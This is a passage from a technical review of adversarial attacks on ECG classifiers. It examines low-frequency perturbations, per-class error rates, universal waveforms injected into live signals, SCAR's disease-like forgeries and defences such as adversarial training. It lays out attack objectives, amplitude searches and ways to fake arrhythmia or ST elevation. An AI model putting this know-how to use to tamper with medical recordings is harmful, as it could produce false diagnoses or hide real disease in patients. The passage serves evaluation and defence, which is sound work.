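Tiwari found that perturbations between 0 and 5 Hz caused the steepest fall in performance. Two other methods in the thesis pointed to similar frequencies: learned masks, which an optimiser adjusts to find the most damaging frequencies, and an analysis of the networks' gradients. Tiwari concluded that the networks rely heavily on the slow waves in the signal.

This result is striking because the band is so narrow. A beat of 187 samples at 125 samples per second lasts about 1.5 seconds, so its Fourier transform has one frequency every 0.67 Hz. Only eight of these frequencies lie between 0 and 5 Hz, counting the constant level, so an attack confined to that band has 15 numbers to choose, compared with 187 for an unrestricted attack on the same beat.

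Ma and Liang's SAP results also suggest that low-frequency perturbations are especially harmful, although they weren't studying frequencies. On beats sampled 125 times per second, the five default kernels together let through about 70% of a 5 Hz wave, 30% of a 10 Hz wave and 12% of a 20 Hz wave. SAP on these beats is therefore largely a low-frequency attack, and it still cut accuracy to 18% at ε = 0.05. PGD does even more damage, but that doesn't rule out slow waves as the most harmful single band, because the best unrestricted perturbation is always at least as strong as the best one confined to a band at the same ε.

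Low-frequency perturbations also suit a real attacker better than the jagged ones PGD produces. ECG equipment removes drift at around 0.5 Hz, but it can't filter out most of the band up to 5 Hz without distorting the recording, because much of the T wave's energy is there.

Tiwari also found that the ECG classifiers were significantly more robust when the attack was barred from changing the band from 5 to 20 Hz, which holds much of the QRS complex. So the slow waves are the weakest point, but changes to the QRS complex add to the damage. The restriction helps diagnose a network but does not defend it, since someone who can edit the file has no reason to avoid those frequencies. Under the same restriction, the seizure classifiers remained very sensitive to slow changes.

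When comparing bands, a tester should report both the peak and RMS size of the attack in each band, because a slow wave and a burst of fast oscillation can have the same peak but very different RMS sizes. The 0–5 Hz attack is also worth running without the constant level. If most of the damage disappears, the network was reacting to the height of the baseline rather than the shape of any wave.

### From lost accuracy to a particular error

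Ma and Liang report no results by class, but because their test set is balanced, overall accuracy equals the average of the five class sensitivities. At ε = 0.05, PGD reduced the Kachuee network's accuracy to 1.56%, so the five sensitivities add up to 7.8%. No single sensitivity can exceed that total, so the network misread at least 92% of the beats in every class.

The same reasoning reveals much less about individual classes at smaller budgets. At ε = 0.01, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 76.3%, so the five sensitivities fell by a total of about 87 percentage points. Each class may have lost about 17 points, or one class may have lost nearly all its sensitivity while the other four lost none. If that class were V, a 15 µV perturbation would make the classifier miss almost every ventricular beat, and overall accuracy would still be 76.3%.

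The accuracy also doesn't show which wrong classes the beats were assigned to. At ε = 0.05, at least 92% of V beats were assigned to the four wrong classes, so at least one of those classes received 23% or more of all V beats. That class could have been N, which would hide the disease, or F, which would hardly matter. Ma and Liang give the true and predicted classes for only one example, an N beat that the MLP labelled V at ε = 0.01.

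Published rates for individual pairs of heartbeat classes are hard to find. In the table below, "none found" means that no published figure was found, though one may well exist. The last column gives the limits just derived for the Kachuee network. The two targeted rates in the bottom row come from Ono and colleagues, who aimed one fixed perturbation at S and another at V, regardless of the beat's true class.

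| True class | To N | To S | To V | To F | To Q | Any wrong class (untargeted, ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | – | none found | none found | none found | none found | at least 92% |
| S | none found | – | none found | none found | none found | at least 92% |
| V | none found | none found | – | none found | none found | at least 92% |
| F | none found | none found | none found | – | none found | at least 92% |
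| Q | none found | none found | none found | none found | – | at least 92% |
| All classes together | none found | 65.4% | 56.2% | none found | none found | 98.4% |

The columns are not comparable. PGD designs a new perturbation for every beat, which is much easier than finding one that works on all of them. Ono and colleagues also used larger amplitudes.

Studies of whole recordings have filled in such tables, for four rhythm classes instead of five beat classes. Lam and colleagues report results for all 12 pairs of classes, but with only ten attacks per pair. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, so a heartbeat table should use many more attacks per pair.

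Part of the table may stay empty because researchers often drop the smaller classes. *ECG heartbeat classification using progressive moving average transform*, for example, excludes F because it makes up less than 0.4% of the beats in its databases, and also removes the unknown beats in Q. It keeps 85,134 N beats, 2,432 S beats and 6,029 V beats from MIT-BIH. A study with these three classes could report only six of the 20 pairs, but those six include the most important ones.

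The computation is manageable. Running 100 steps of PGD towards each of the four wrong classes for all 21,892 beats in the public test file takes about 8.8 million forward and backward passes through a small network. Ma and Liang have published their code, and a tester would mainly need to switch to a targeted loss and save the resulting labels.

The uneven spread of beats across patients is a bigger problem than computing time. *A new hierarchical method for inter-patient heartbeat classification using random projections* gives results by recording for the usual patient-wise test set. Of the 1,837 S beats, 1,382 come from recording 232, so a success rate for S to N on this set would mostly reflect one patient. The V beats are less concentrated, but four of the 22 recordings supply three-quarters of them. A tester should therefore report the rate for each recording as well as the overall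 rate, or at least repeat the calculation without recording 232.

### Which classes move most easily

Tiwari reports that the minority classes were disproportionately susceptible to attack. If this holds generally, it is bad for patients, because those classes include the ectopic beats that a monitor has to catch. At least three explanations are possible, but they can be only partly tested with the published results.

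The simplest explanation is that the network has seen too few examples of the rare classes. A class with few training beats may occupy a small region of the input space, so that every beat in it lies close to the boundary. Researchers commonly try to compensate by balancing the training data. Ma and Liang copied rare beats until every class was equally large. *ECG-ATK-GAN* (2021), a study of a defence, raised S, V and F to 10,000 beats each with SMOTE, which creates artificial beats by interpolating between similar real ones. Both methods give the rare classes more weight in training, but neither adds new patients or new kinds of beat.

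Scarcity of training beats can't explain the general collapse. About 83% of the beats in the public training file are N, so the network was trained on tens of thousands of different normal beats, yet it still misclassified at least 92% of N beats at ε = 0.05. Any effect of scarcity would have to appear at smaller budgets, where some classes could fail before others. A direct test would be to retrain the network with only as many different N beats as there are V beats. If N then becomes as easy to push into another class as V, the number of training beats explains the difference between them.

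A second possibility is that some classes have similar shapes. An S beat usually spreads through the ventricles by the normal route, so its QRS complex tends to look like that of an N beat, while a V beat's is usually wide. Fusion (F) beats fall in between. If this explanation is right, an attack should need only small changes to make the classifier label an S or F beat as N, and larger changes for a V beat.

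Results on unaltered beats are consistent with this. *HCTG-Net*, a 2025 classifier tested on MIT-BIH, separates V very well, which its developers attribute to features such as the widened QRS complex. The hierarchical method finds 91% of S beats and 94% of V beats, but only 42% of the beats it labels S are S, compared with 91% of those it labels V. Ono and colleagues also found S easier to imitate than V, with less than half the amplitude. That supports the explanation from shape and counts somewhat against scarcity, because S has fewer beats than V, and a class with fewer beats should occupy a smaller region that is harder to reach.

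But good separation of clean beats is weak evidence that they lie far from the boundary. HCTG-Net recognises 99.7% of Q beats, while the Kachuee network, attacked at ε = 0.05, kept the right label for at most 7.8% of them. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it suggests that a class can be easy to recognise on clean data and still be easy to attack. Measuring the smallest successful change for each pair of classes on a single network would settle the question. If shape is the explanation, the pairs that the network confuses on clean beats should also be the ones that need the smallest changes.

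The third possible reason is that cutting out single beats removes timing information. An S beat comes early, and its P wave often has an unusual shape. Kachuee's cuts begin at the beat's own R-peak, so they leave out the interval before the beat, its P wave and the first half of its QRS complex. The network has to recognise an S beat from what comes after the R-peak. Some timing information remains, because the cut includes the next R-peak if it comes soon enough, and the start of the padding shows the typical beat period in that window.

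Timing is hard to fake with a small perturbation. An R-peak is above 0.9 on the network's scale, so a change of 0.05 can't erase or move it. A P wave of 0.1 mV is only 0.07 high in a 1.5 mV window, so the same change could remove most of it. A network that lost the timing of its S beats would have to rely more on low, slow features, which are the ones an attacker can alter. Tiwari's finding about the 0–5 Hz band fits such a network, but it would also fit one that learned to use the T wave.

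Timing alone does not solve the problem. The hierarchical method uses RR intervals and still has low precision for S. In recording 232, 99.9% of its S labels are correct, but only 24% are correct in recording 222 and 6% in recording 202. Patients with irregular rhythms have many ordinary beats that come early, so a classifier that relies on timing may label them S even without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues' network would suit a proper test because it receives the beat's timing as two separate ratios. A tester could train one version with the ratios and one without, then attack only the heartbeat signal in both (128 samples in each of two channels), leaving the ratios at their true values. If missing timing information makes S beats vulnerable, making the network misclassify S as N should be much harder in the version with the ratios. The difference should be smaller for V to N, because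 a V beat's shape already distinguishes it.

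## One perturbation for many beats, and injection into the signal

PGD and the distance-minimising attacks compute a new perturbation for every stored beat or recording. An attacker who adds a signal during a live recording can't do that, because the next beat hasn't happened yet. They have to prepare a universal perturbation, one fixed waveform meant to work on many different beats, and add it without knowing exactly what signal it will combine with. In the published tests on single beats, universal perturbations needed several times the amplitude of tailored ones, and the one detailed experiment on a person rarely produced the intended class.

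### What the attacker no longer controls

PGD chooses a value for each sample, and those values match the network's gradient only if they are added to the samples they were computed for. For example, if the best perturbation alternates between +ε and −ε from one sample to the next, at 125 samples per second, then a delay of 8 milliseconds (one sample) reverses every sign, and the attack pushes the beat away from the target class.

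Ono and colleagues then filter the signal to keep only frequencies between 0.5 and 50 Hz before classifying it, so any part of the perturbation outside that band has no effect.

Attacks that inject a pulse into the signal have to account for beat detection, unlike attacks on stored beats. A tall pulse can look like a QRS complex, so the software detects a heartbeat that never happened and cuts the signal in the wrong places. The labels may then change for reasons unrelated to the perturbation's design. In preliminary experiments, Ono and colleagues found that limiting the pulse's amplitude was the simplest way to prevent this.

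Beat detectors also fail without any attack. *Beyond MIT-BIH*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a beat-labelling model whose beat counts correlated with the true counts at 0.68 overall, but at −0.42 when the heart rate was above 120 beats per minute. Training the model to find R-peaks as well as label beats raised these correlations to 0.96 and 0.78. A tester should therefore compare the number of beats detected with and without the perturbation.

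The waveform also has to work on people whose ECGs the attacker has never seen, and it should be short. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker injecting a signal has to be near the victim, so a shorter attack is less likely to be discovered. Ono and colleagues add that the heart rate is more likely to change during a long perturbation, and they keep theirs shorter than one heartbeat.

### Expectation over transformation

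Both groups deal with unknown timing through expectation over transformation, a method that Athalye and colleagues developed for image classifiers. The attacker lists the ways in which the input might vary and looks for the perturbation that works best on average across all of them. Ono and colleagues choose the waveform δ as follows:

maximise E[log P(t | b + T(δ; s))] − λ · Σ |M(f) · F(f; δ)|

In the first term, b is a random beat of any class, s is a random shift in time, and T(δ; s) is the waveform moved by that shift. P is the probability that the network gives to the target class, t, and E is the average over beats and shifts. (The second term is the frequency penalty, explained below.)

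Nobody can compute this average over every combination, so an optimiser estimates it:

1. Draw some beats at random, and a random shift for each.
2. Add the shifted waveform to each beat.
3. Compute the average log-probability of the target class and its gradient with respect to δ.
4. Adjust δ, keeping it within the amplitude limit.
5. Repeat with new beats and new shifts.

Averaging over shifts greatly weakens the attack. For example, suppose a linear score over four samples has weights of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4. With perfect timing, a perturbation limited to 0.1 per sample can raise the score by 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.1. If the perturbation is equally likely to start at any of the four samples, wrapping around at the end, each of its values is multiplied by each weight equally often. Because the weights add up to zero, the average gain is zero for any perturbation.

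A universal attack with unknown timing has to exploit a property of the classifier that does not depend on position. Convolutional filters have such a property because they respond to a local shape wherever it occurs. This helps the network recognise a wide QRS complex in different positions, and it probably also helps an attacker who can't time the perturbation to the beat.

The average log-probability can also favour a waveform with a lower success rate. Suppose one waveform gives two beats target probabilities of 55% and 1%, and another gives both of them 40%, with 60% for the true class. Only the first waveform fools the network, on one of the two beats. But the average log-probability is −2.6 for the first and −0.9 for the second, so the optimiser would select the second. A low success rate may therefore partly reflect the choice of objective, and a tester could try a loss based on logits,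 like Carlini and Wagner's.

### Keeping the waveform inside the filter's band

In the second term of the formula, F(f; δ) is the strength of frequency f in the waveform. M(f) is 1 for frequencies the filter will remove and 0 for those it will keep, so the sum measures how much of the waveform would be lost. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The penalty discourages forbidden frequencies but doesn't exclude them. It can never reach zero, because Ono and colleagues restrict the waveform to values between 0 and a maximum, A. A waveform that never goes below zero has a positive average, and a filter that starts at 0.5 Hz removes that average. If a pulse with a mean height of 0.1 fills a third of every beat, it raises the average by 0.033. Filtering then lowers the trace by 0.033, both during and between pulses.

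Chen and colleagues use a hard constraint instead. They transform the perturbation into its frequencies, set those below 0.05 Hz and at 50 and 60 Hz to zero, and transform it back at every step. With h for this filter and τ for a random shift, their objective is:

minimise E[D(τ(x + h(δ)), τ(x))] + c · E[−log P(t | τ(x + h(δ)))]

subject to ε₁ < E[D(τ(x + h(δ)), τ(x))] < ε₂

D is the distance between the altered and original recordings, and c sets the trade-off between a small distance and a successful attack, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack. As printed, the formula shifts the whole altered recording, but a mistimed attack shifts only the perturbation, δ. Chen and colleagues shift only δ in their tests, and a re-implementation should do the same.

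The lower bound, ε₁, is unusual because it requires the change to exceed a minimum size. Chen and colleagues say that a sufficiently large ε₁ makes the perturbation work under most shifts and on other recordings of the same class. They are probably right, but because of this minimum, a high success rate for the attack is not evidence that small changes are enough to fool the classifier.

### ECGadv on a simulated live signal

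Chen and colleagues tested the live-signal version of ECGadv only in software, with the same rhythm classifier and four classes as in their attack on stored recordings. For each of the 12 source–target pairs, they made ten 30-second perturbations, each computed from a single recording. They added these to 100 other recordings from the same source class, with 200 random shifts.

Before adding each perturbation, they passed it through one of two filters. One was the filter that the attack had used in training. The other combined a more conventional filter for slow drift with notch filters for power-supply hum. These are the success rates with the second filter, which the attack had not trained on:

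| True class | To Normal | To AF | To Other | To Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 100% | 100% | 99.75% |
| AF | 99.96% | – | 99.86% | 100% |
| Other | 99.73% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Noise | 97.45% | 100% | 98.76% | – |

The rates with the first filter differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. These perturbations are universal within a class, so the attacker has to know the class of the patient's rhythm, such as AF, but does not need that patient's ECG.

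These rates are suspiciously high. When Chen and colleagues tailored a perturbation to each stored recording and minimised the L2 distance, they changed the classification of 97.2% of AF recordings and 95.0% of Other recordings to Normal. The fixed perturbations did better on both, even though they were applied to unfamiliar recordings with random timing. A tailored perturbation can always do at least as well as a fixed one of the same size, so either the fixed ones must have been larger or the search for the tailored ones must have stopped too early.

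Chen and colleagues don't report the values of ε₁ and ε₂ or the size of the finished perturbations. Their three cardiologists read only the stored recordings, so nobody has checked whether the live-signal versions keep their original diagnosis. This matters most for the three pairs that end in Noise. If a perturbation makes a trace look noisy, a person would agree with the network's new label, so the label would not be a mistake. A control with random perturbations of the same size would also help, but the paper has none.

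The filters were also mild, leaving everything from 0.05 to 50 Hz and everything above 60 Hz in place. The hand-held device that made these recordings passes only 0.5 to 40 Hz, so it would remove more of a perturbation injected in front of it than the filters in the simulation did.

### Shorter windows and hidden disease

Chen and colleagues then shortened the perturbation from 30 seconds to 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 seconds. The success rate fell a lot for most pairs, but slowly or hardly at all when the target was Other. Among the remaining targets, it fell most slowly for AF.

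They suggest that Other is easy to reach because it covers so many different rhythms, and that the network labels a whole recording AF if any part of it looks like AF. Both explanations are plausible. If the second is right, an attacker can fake AF by altering only part of the recording, but hiding AF is harder because the untouched part still shows it. For rhythm classifiers, short injections would therefore be more of a threat to healthy people, who may get a false diagnosis, than to patients whose disease might go unnoticed.

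A beat classifier does not have this protection because it classifies each beat separately. An attacker who wants to hide one V beat needs to disturb only that beat, but would have to know that it was coming or else disturb every beat.

### Adversarial beats in simulation

Ono and colleagues trained their own copy of the Kachuee network, a beat classifier, and attacked it. They made two waveforms, which they call "adversarial beats", one to make the classifier label any beat as S and the other to make it label any beat as V.

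To find the smallest workable amplitude, they started with a limit of 1.0, the full height of the network's input, and lowered it by 0.1 at a time. After each reduction, they retrained the waveform and kept the lower limit only if the success rate stayed above a threshold. Otherwise, they returned to the previous limit and halved the step. They stopped after five failures in a row.

| | Aimed at S | Aimed at V |
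|---|---|---|
| Amplitude (model units) | 0.1875 | 0.4 |
| Amplitude for a signal spanning 1.5 mV | 281 µV | 600 µV |
| L2 norm | 1.44 | 5.51 |
| Success rate in simulation | 65.4% | 56.2% |

The amplitudes fit this procedure. For S, the search would have accepted 0.2, rejected 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and then accepted 0.1875. For V, it would have accepted 0.4 and rejected every lower value it tried, ending at about 0.394.

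The final success rate of 65.4% for S follows from the search procedure, which kept lowering the amplitude until the rate was about to fall below the 65% threshold. The informative result is therefore the amplitude of 0.1875. For V, Ono and colleagues lowered the threshold because they could not reach a similar success rate without a very large amplitude.

Even the smaller waveform is taller than a typical P wave, and the larger one is more than half the height of a typical R-peak. In Ma and Liang's tests, PGD with an amplitude of only 0.05 made a network of the same design misread 98% of beats. The fixed waveforms were about four and eight times as tall and succeeded less often. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because any error counted as a success for PGD, while the fixed waveforms had to make the network predict one particular class. But most of the difference probably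 comes from having to use one waveform for every beat at an unknown position.

The norms also suggest that Ono and colleagues' network took a longer input than the 187 samples in the public Kachuee files. Dividing a waveform's L2 norm by its amplitude and squaring the result gives the fewest samples it could occupy, which is 59 for S and 190 for V, and Ono and colleagues say that their waveforms are shorter than a beat. Their amplitudes may therefore not carry over exactly to a network trained on those files. The V waveform also had about 15 times the energy of the S waveform, so V was much harder to imitate than the difference in amplitude alone suggests.

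The 65.4% success rate comes from training. Ono and colleagues then added the waveforms, randomly shifted, to test beats. They chart the resulting errors by class and say they agree with the training rates, but they give no overall success rate for the test beats. They also don't say whether beats already in the target class counted as successes. They balanced the classes, so about a fifth of the beats would have been S before the attack. If all of these kept their label and counted as successes, the success rate on the other four classes would be about 57% for S, and by the same reasoning about 45% for V.

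### Adversarial beats on a volunteer

Ono and colleagues then added the waveforms to the ECG of a volunteer with no heart disorder while recording it. Each trial lasted two minutes. They ran ten trials with each waveform, injecting it 40 times per trial, and ten trials with no injection. All of the volunteer's beats should have been labelled N.

| Average number of beats per trial | No injection | Aimed at S | Aimed at V |
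|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled N | 138.6 | 124.2 | 112.6 |
| Labelled S | 11.6 | 16.4 | 44.9 |
| Labelled V | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Labelled F | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Labelled Q | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| All beats | 150.2 | 140.6 | 161.1 |

The S waveform added 4.8 beats labelled S, and the V waveform added 3.1 labelled V, which the paper summarizes as 3 to 5 successes in 40 attempts. The success rates were 12% for S and 8% for V, compared with 65.4% and 56.2% in simulation.

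The evidence is stronger for V than for S. The network never labelled a beat V without an injection, but it did so about 31 times over the ten trials with the V waveform. For S, it already made 11.6 errors per trial without an injection. An increase of 4.8 would be unlikely by chance if those errors were independent, but they all came from one person and may well have been more common in some trials than in others. Ono and colleagues give no figures for individual trials.

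The V waveform mostly produced another class. It added 33.3 beats labelled S, more than ten times as many as it added to V. Altogether, the number of beats with an abnormal label rose from 11.6 to 48.5 per trial. As a targeted attack on V, the experiment largely failed. As an untargeted attack, it was far more disruptive than "3 to 5" suggests, adding 37 false labels for 40 injections. (This doesn't mean that 37 of the 40 worked, because one pulse could have disturbed two neighbouring beats.)

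Some of those labels may belong to injected pulses that the software counted as heartbeats. It detected 11 more beats per trial with the V waveform than without any injection. The V waveform was more than half as tall as an R-peak, and a detector could easily count some pulses of that height as heartbeats. The volunteer's heart might instead have been beating faster, at 81 beats per minute compared with 75. Heart rate evidently did vary between trials, because the software detected ten fewer beats than in the control with the S waveform, which was less than half as tall as an R-peak. A separate recording of the volunteer's unaltered signal during the injections would have shown whether the extra beats were real.

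The experiment also lacks a noise control. Any pulse with a height of 0.4 might make this network label a healthy beat as S, so a tester should also inject scrambled pulses with the same height and frequency band.

### Why the success rate fell

Ono and colleagues partly blame the equipment, which did not reproduce the waveform exactly. They also matched the waveform's length to the average beat interval over five seconds, so the length was wrong for any beat longer or shorter than average.

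Another of their explanations is that each beat is rescaled to values between 0 and 1. If a pulse of 0.4 lands on the R-peak, the highest point rises to 1.4, and rescaling divides the whole beat by 1.4, so the other waves shrink by 29%. The same pulse elsewhere in the beat would not change the scale. Training the waveform with random shifts should account for this, but only if the attacker rescales the beat after each shift, as the real system does.

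Another, simpler possible reason is that the simulated rates are averages over beats of all classes, while the volunteer had only N beats. If the V waveform worked well on F beats and badly on N beats, it would fail on a healthy person even with perfect equipment. The N-to-V errors in the paper's chart for the test beats are therefore a better guide to this volunteer's likely results than the pooled 56.2%.

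Some of the loss may come from the network itself, which was new to the volunteer and mislabelled 7.7% of their ordinary beats. *Beyond MIT-BIH* found a similar problem on a larger scale. In a collection its model had not trained on, the model flagged 93% of the recordings with ventricular ectopic beats, but only half of the recordings it flagged had them. Any live test therefore needs an unattacked control from the same person.

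Ono and colleagues had full access to the network they attacked, and they expect an attacker without that access to do worse. They also acknowledge that the waveforms add prominent noise and that a specialist looking at the trace would become suspicious. Their attack therefore mainly threatens systems in which nobody looks at the ECG.

### The 2026 journal version

The same four researchers published a longer study in January 2026. According to Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!*, the study is titled *Adversarial Beats: Feasibility Study of Spoofed Arrhythmia in Automated Electrocardiogram Diagnosis* and appeared in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems*.

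Its main result, a success rate of 42.1%, is not comparable with the 8% for V in 2021 because the two figures measure different things. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the study, 42.1% is the chance of producing seven false V beats per minute. The aim was to fake cardiomyopathy, a heart-muscle disease that frequent premature ventricular beats can cause. This probably means that a success is a minute with at least seven false V beats, so the rate is a percentage of minutes, not of injected beats.

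On that reading, the attack did improve. In 2021, the V waveform produced 3.1 false V beats in two minutes, or about 1.5 per minute. If these occurred independently, roughly one minute in 900 would have seven or more. For 42.1% of minutes to have that many, the average would have to be about six per minute, four times the 2021 rate.

OwnYourAI's summary could also mean that 42.1% of injections succeeded, producing seven false V beats per minute. That would require about 17 injections per minute, close to the 2021 rate of 20 per minute, so this reading can't be ruled out. The summary comes from a company that sells AI services, and it doesn't give the number of volunteers or minutes tested. The journal article itself would be a safer source for the definition of success behind the 42.1%.

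One successful minute also does not establish a diagnosis. Seven beats per minute adds up to 10,080 per day only if the rate holds around the clock. An attacker who can try three separate minutes has about an 81% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. But a single success helps the attacker only if a doctor or a program judges the patient on one minute.

### Perturbations that look like disease

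SCAR, a December 2025 attack by Jia and Liao, makes visible changes to the ECG that have the smoothness and frequencies of a real heart signal. They argue that a limit of 10 µV is too small for a universal attack, because people's ECGs differ too much, and that doctors would dismiss jagged noise as an artefact.

It attacks networks that classify whole recordings with 12 leads, so its results do not apply to single beats. Its objective is:

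maximise E[L(f(x + v), y)], with v inside the set of permitted waveforms

Here v is the universal perturbation and L is the loss for the true class, y. The permitted waveforms stay below 15 Hz and vary smoothly over about 50 milliseconds. They can reach 0.1 mV in the limb leads and the first chest lead, and 0.2 mV in the other five chest leads. SCAR filters and smooths the gradient at every step, much as Han and colleagues' smoothed attack does. The comparison method computes a universal perturbation with DeepFool and filters it afterwards, under the same limits.

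| Recordings and network | Filtered afterwards | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, the network used to build the attack | 80.3% | 82.5% |
| PTB-XL, a ResNet | 16.6% | 58.1% |
| PTB-XL, a convolutional network combined with a transformer | 34.8% | 31.0% |
| CPSC2018, a convolutional network | 25.3% | 29.2% |
| Chapman–Shaoxing, a convolutional network | 31.1% | 35.4% |

SCAR's advantage is large only for the ResNet. On the combined network it did slightly worse than the simpler method, and on the two other collections it fooled the network about a third of the time. A waveform built from the Chapman–Shaoxing recordings transferred even less well, fooling a network on CPSC2018 only 8.4% of the time. An attacker without access to the target network or its training data would fail more than half the time in most of these settings.

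Any wrong class counted as a success, but in 90.2% of successes the network predicted myocardial infarction (a heart attack). If the denominators match, that is about 74% of all the PTB-XL recordings tested. Jia and Liao explain that the waveform raises the ST segment (between the QRS complex and the T wave), and a raised ST segment is a classic sign of a heart attack. They think this is the easiest way to fool the network with smooth changes. The perturbations they filtered afterwards led to a wider mix of classes.

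### Is a forged trace an adversarial example?

An adversarial example requires the network's classification to differ from a person's reading of the same signal. Unlike the changes made by Han and colleagues, SCAR's are meant to be noticed and believed. SCAR's limits allow changes as large as the ST elevation that can indicate a heart attack by the usual criteria, which is 0.1 mV, or about 0.2 mV in some chest leads.

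An altered trace is an adversarial example if a cardiologist reads it as normal but the network classifies it as a heart attack. If the cardiologist also sees a heart attack, the network has classified the trace correctly, and the label is wrong for the patient because someone forged the recording. Training the network to ignore such a trace could even make it miss real heart attacks. It would be better to check that nobody has altered the file, or to compare it with the patient's earlier ECGs.

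The published results do not show how many of SCAR's successes belong in each group. Jia and Liao say that cardiologists judged changes below 0.2 mV in the chest leads to be consistent with plausible disease, but not how many cardiologists took part, how many traces they saw or what diagnoses they gave. If cardiologists read a heart attack in half of the traces that fooled the original network, the 82.5% success rate would split into about 41% adversarial examples and 41% forgeries.

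The forgery also may not convince a cardiologist on every recording. A real ST elevation follows the QRS complex in each beat. SCAR adds the same waveform at the same moments to every recording, and its published method includes no step to align the waveform with the heartbeats. In a patient with a different heart rate, the bumps would fall on the ST segment in some beats and on other waves in the rest. Jia and Liao show a convincing example close up, but a reader with the whole trace might see the bumps drift from beat to beat. For the same reason, their results don't show that SCAR would work on a live signal with unknown timing.

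Jia and Liao also describe a version limited to 5 Hz, which they say is visually indistinguishable from the original recording, but they give no success rate for it. If they are right, this version would be an adversarial example in the ordinary sense and would fit Tiwari's finding that heartbeat classifiers are most sensitive to slow waves.

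## Testing classifiers that have been hardened against attack

Attacks usually find errors in undefended heartbeat classifiers, which proves that adversarial examples exist, but they often find none in hardened ones. That result is harder to interpret, because either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or the defence has only made one hard to find. Most papers that propose a defence report higher accuracy under attack, but in at least two cases a different attack with the same budget found many more errors.

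### Training on attacked beats

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data. Ma and Liang did it as follows:

1. Take a batch of beats and run ten steps of PGD against the network in its current state.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the original beats and for the attacked copies, using the true labels for both.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the average of the two losses.
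4. Repeat with new perturbations, because the old ones targeted weights that have since changed.

Adversarial training at ε = 0.1 raised the Kachuee network's accuracy on MIT-BIH beats from 0% to 64.7% under a 100-step PGD attack with the same ε. Clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 91.2%, and training took 9.2 hours instead of 1.3.

The hardened network lost its protection when perturbations were slightly larger than those used in training, and at ε = 0.2 it labelled fewer than 1% of beats correctly. Training on larger perturbations did not help. A network trained at ε = 0.3 had only 13.5% accuracy at 0.1 and 2.6% at 0.2. Ma and Liang suggest that very large perturbations push training examples across the best possible class boundary, which would reduce clean accuracy too. This explanation fits their results on whole recordings, but the beat classifier trained at 0.3 still scored 93.2% on clean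 beats. That classifier may instead have learned to recognise ten-step attacks without becoming robust to stronger ones.

Hospitals that cannot pool their ECGs could use the same method in federated training, where each trains a copy of the network on its own patients and shares only the weights. Perturbations made against one hospital's copy may work less well on the combined network, so a tester should attack the combined network directly.

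Protection against one kind of attack may not extend to another. In their study of SCAR, the attack that imitates heart disease, Jia and Liao found that training a network on PGD examples also protected it against SCAR. Networks trained on SCAR examples had only 2.98% robustness against noise attacks, compared with 4.1% for standard models under PGD. Training on a mixture of both gave 90.2% robustness and 71.2% accuracy on unaltered recordings. An attack should not raise accuracy, so the 90.2% probably counts only recordings that the network classified correctly before the attack. Robustness measured over all recordings would then be about 64%.

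### A classifier that also looks for tampering

*ECG-ATK-GAN* combines training on attacked beats with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator network produces imitation beats and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. Here, the discriminator also labels each beat as N, S, V or F, and as attacked or not.

The paper reports 99.2% accuracy on clean MIT-BIH beats, 98.4% under PGD at ε = 0.01, and 71.9% under the black-box attack HopSkipJump, for which it states no budget. It has no undefended baseline because the rival networks were also trained on attacked beats. One of them, the Kachuee design, scored 87.2% under PGD and 68.6% under HopSkipJump.

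These accuracies are consistent with an average over four yes-or-no questions (N or not, S or not, and so on), in which a mislabelled beat still gets two of the four answers right. They can't be the share of beats labelled correctly, because under HopSkipJump the classifier recognised 45% of N beats, 35% of S, 36% of V and 32% of F, and no mix of those classes gives 71.9%. On that basis, the share labelled correctly is about 98% on clean beats, 97% under PGD and 44% under HopSkipJump.

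A bigger problem is that the test perturbations seem to target an earlier version of the discriminator. As the paper describes the procedure, the team made attacked copies of the training and test beats first, then trained the classifier on the attacked training beats. The HopSkipJump result supports this reading. HopSkipJump returns only inputs that its target network gets wrong, so a successful run against the finished classifier should leave almost no correct labels.

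### Making the output less sensitive

Ma and Liang's own defence needs no attacked examples. In the linear approximation, a perturbation limited to ε can lower the logit of the true class by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. They divide this by the logit itself to get a noise-to-signal ratio:

R = ε · Σ|wᵢ| / |z|

Training adds β · log(R + 1) to the loss for each correctly labelled beat, where β sets the strength of the penalty and ε is set to 1. Other terms in the loss push the correct class's logit towards 1 and the rest towards 0. If the correct class's logit is 1 and the 187 weights average 0.02 in absolute value, a perturbation of 0.1 can lower the logit by 0.37. Halving the weights reduces that drop to 0.19.

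R covers only the weights of the true class, although an attack can also raise the logit of a wrong class. Even so, the method did better than adversarial training, keeping 72.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD at ε = 0.1 and losing almost no accuracy on clean beats. Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the slopes of all the logits, kept 50.1% accuracy.

The result may depend partly on chance in training. On the validation beats, accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 58% with β = 0.2, 74% with 0.3, 53% with 0.4 and 72% with 0.7. This erratic pattern suggests that two networks trained with the same β could also differ a lot. Ma and Liang picked the best network, and its test result confirms that it is good, but someone repeating the training might get a weaker one.

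Chen, Si and colleagues (2024) changed the network itself in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*. Their design, CASLCNet, has two unusual parts. The first suppresses channels, which are the outputs of individual filters. A small auxiliary classifier learns a weight for how much each channel matters to each class. It then predicts a class, and the network multiplies each channel by its weight for that class.

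The second part replaces the usual final layers with units that measure a distance:

u = max|xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If no input to such a unit changes by more than 0.1, its output can't change by more than 0.1 either, and the same holds for any number of these layers in a row. This property is called a Lipschitz bound of 1. But the bound covers only changes in the 512 features that enter these layers. The ordinary convolutional layers before them can still turn a small change in voltage into a large change in a feature, so the whole network has no such guarantee.

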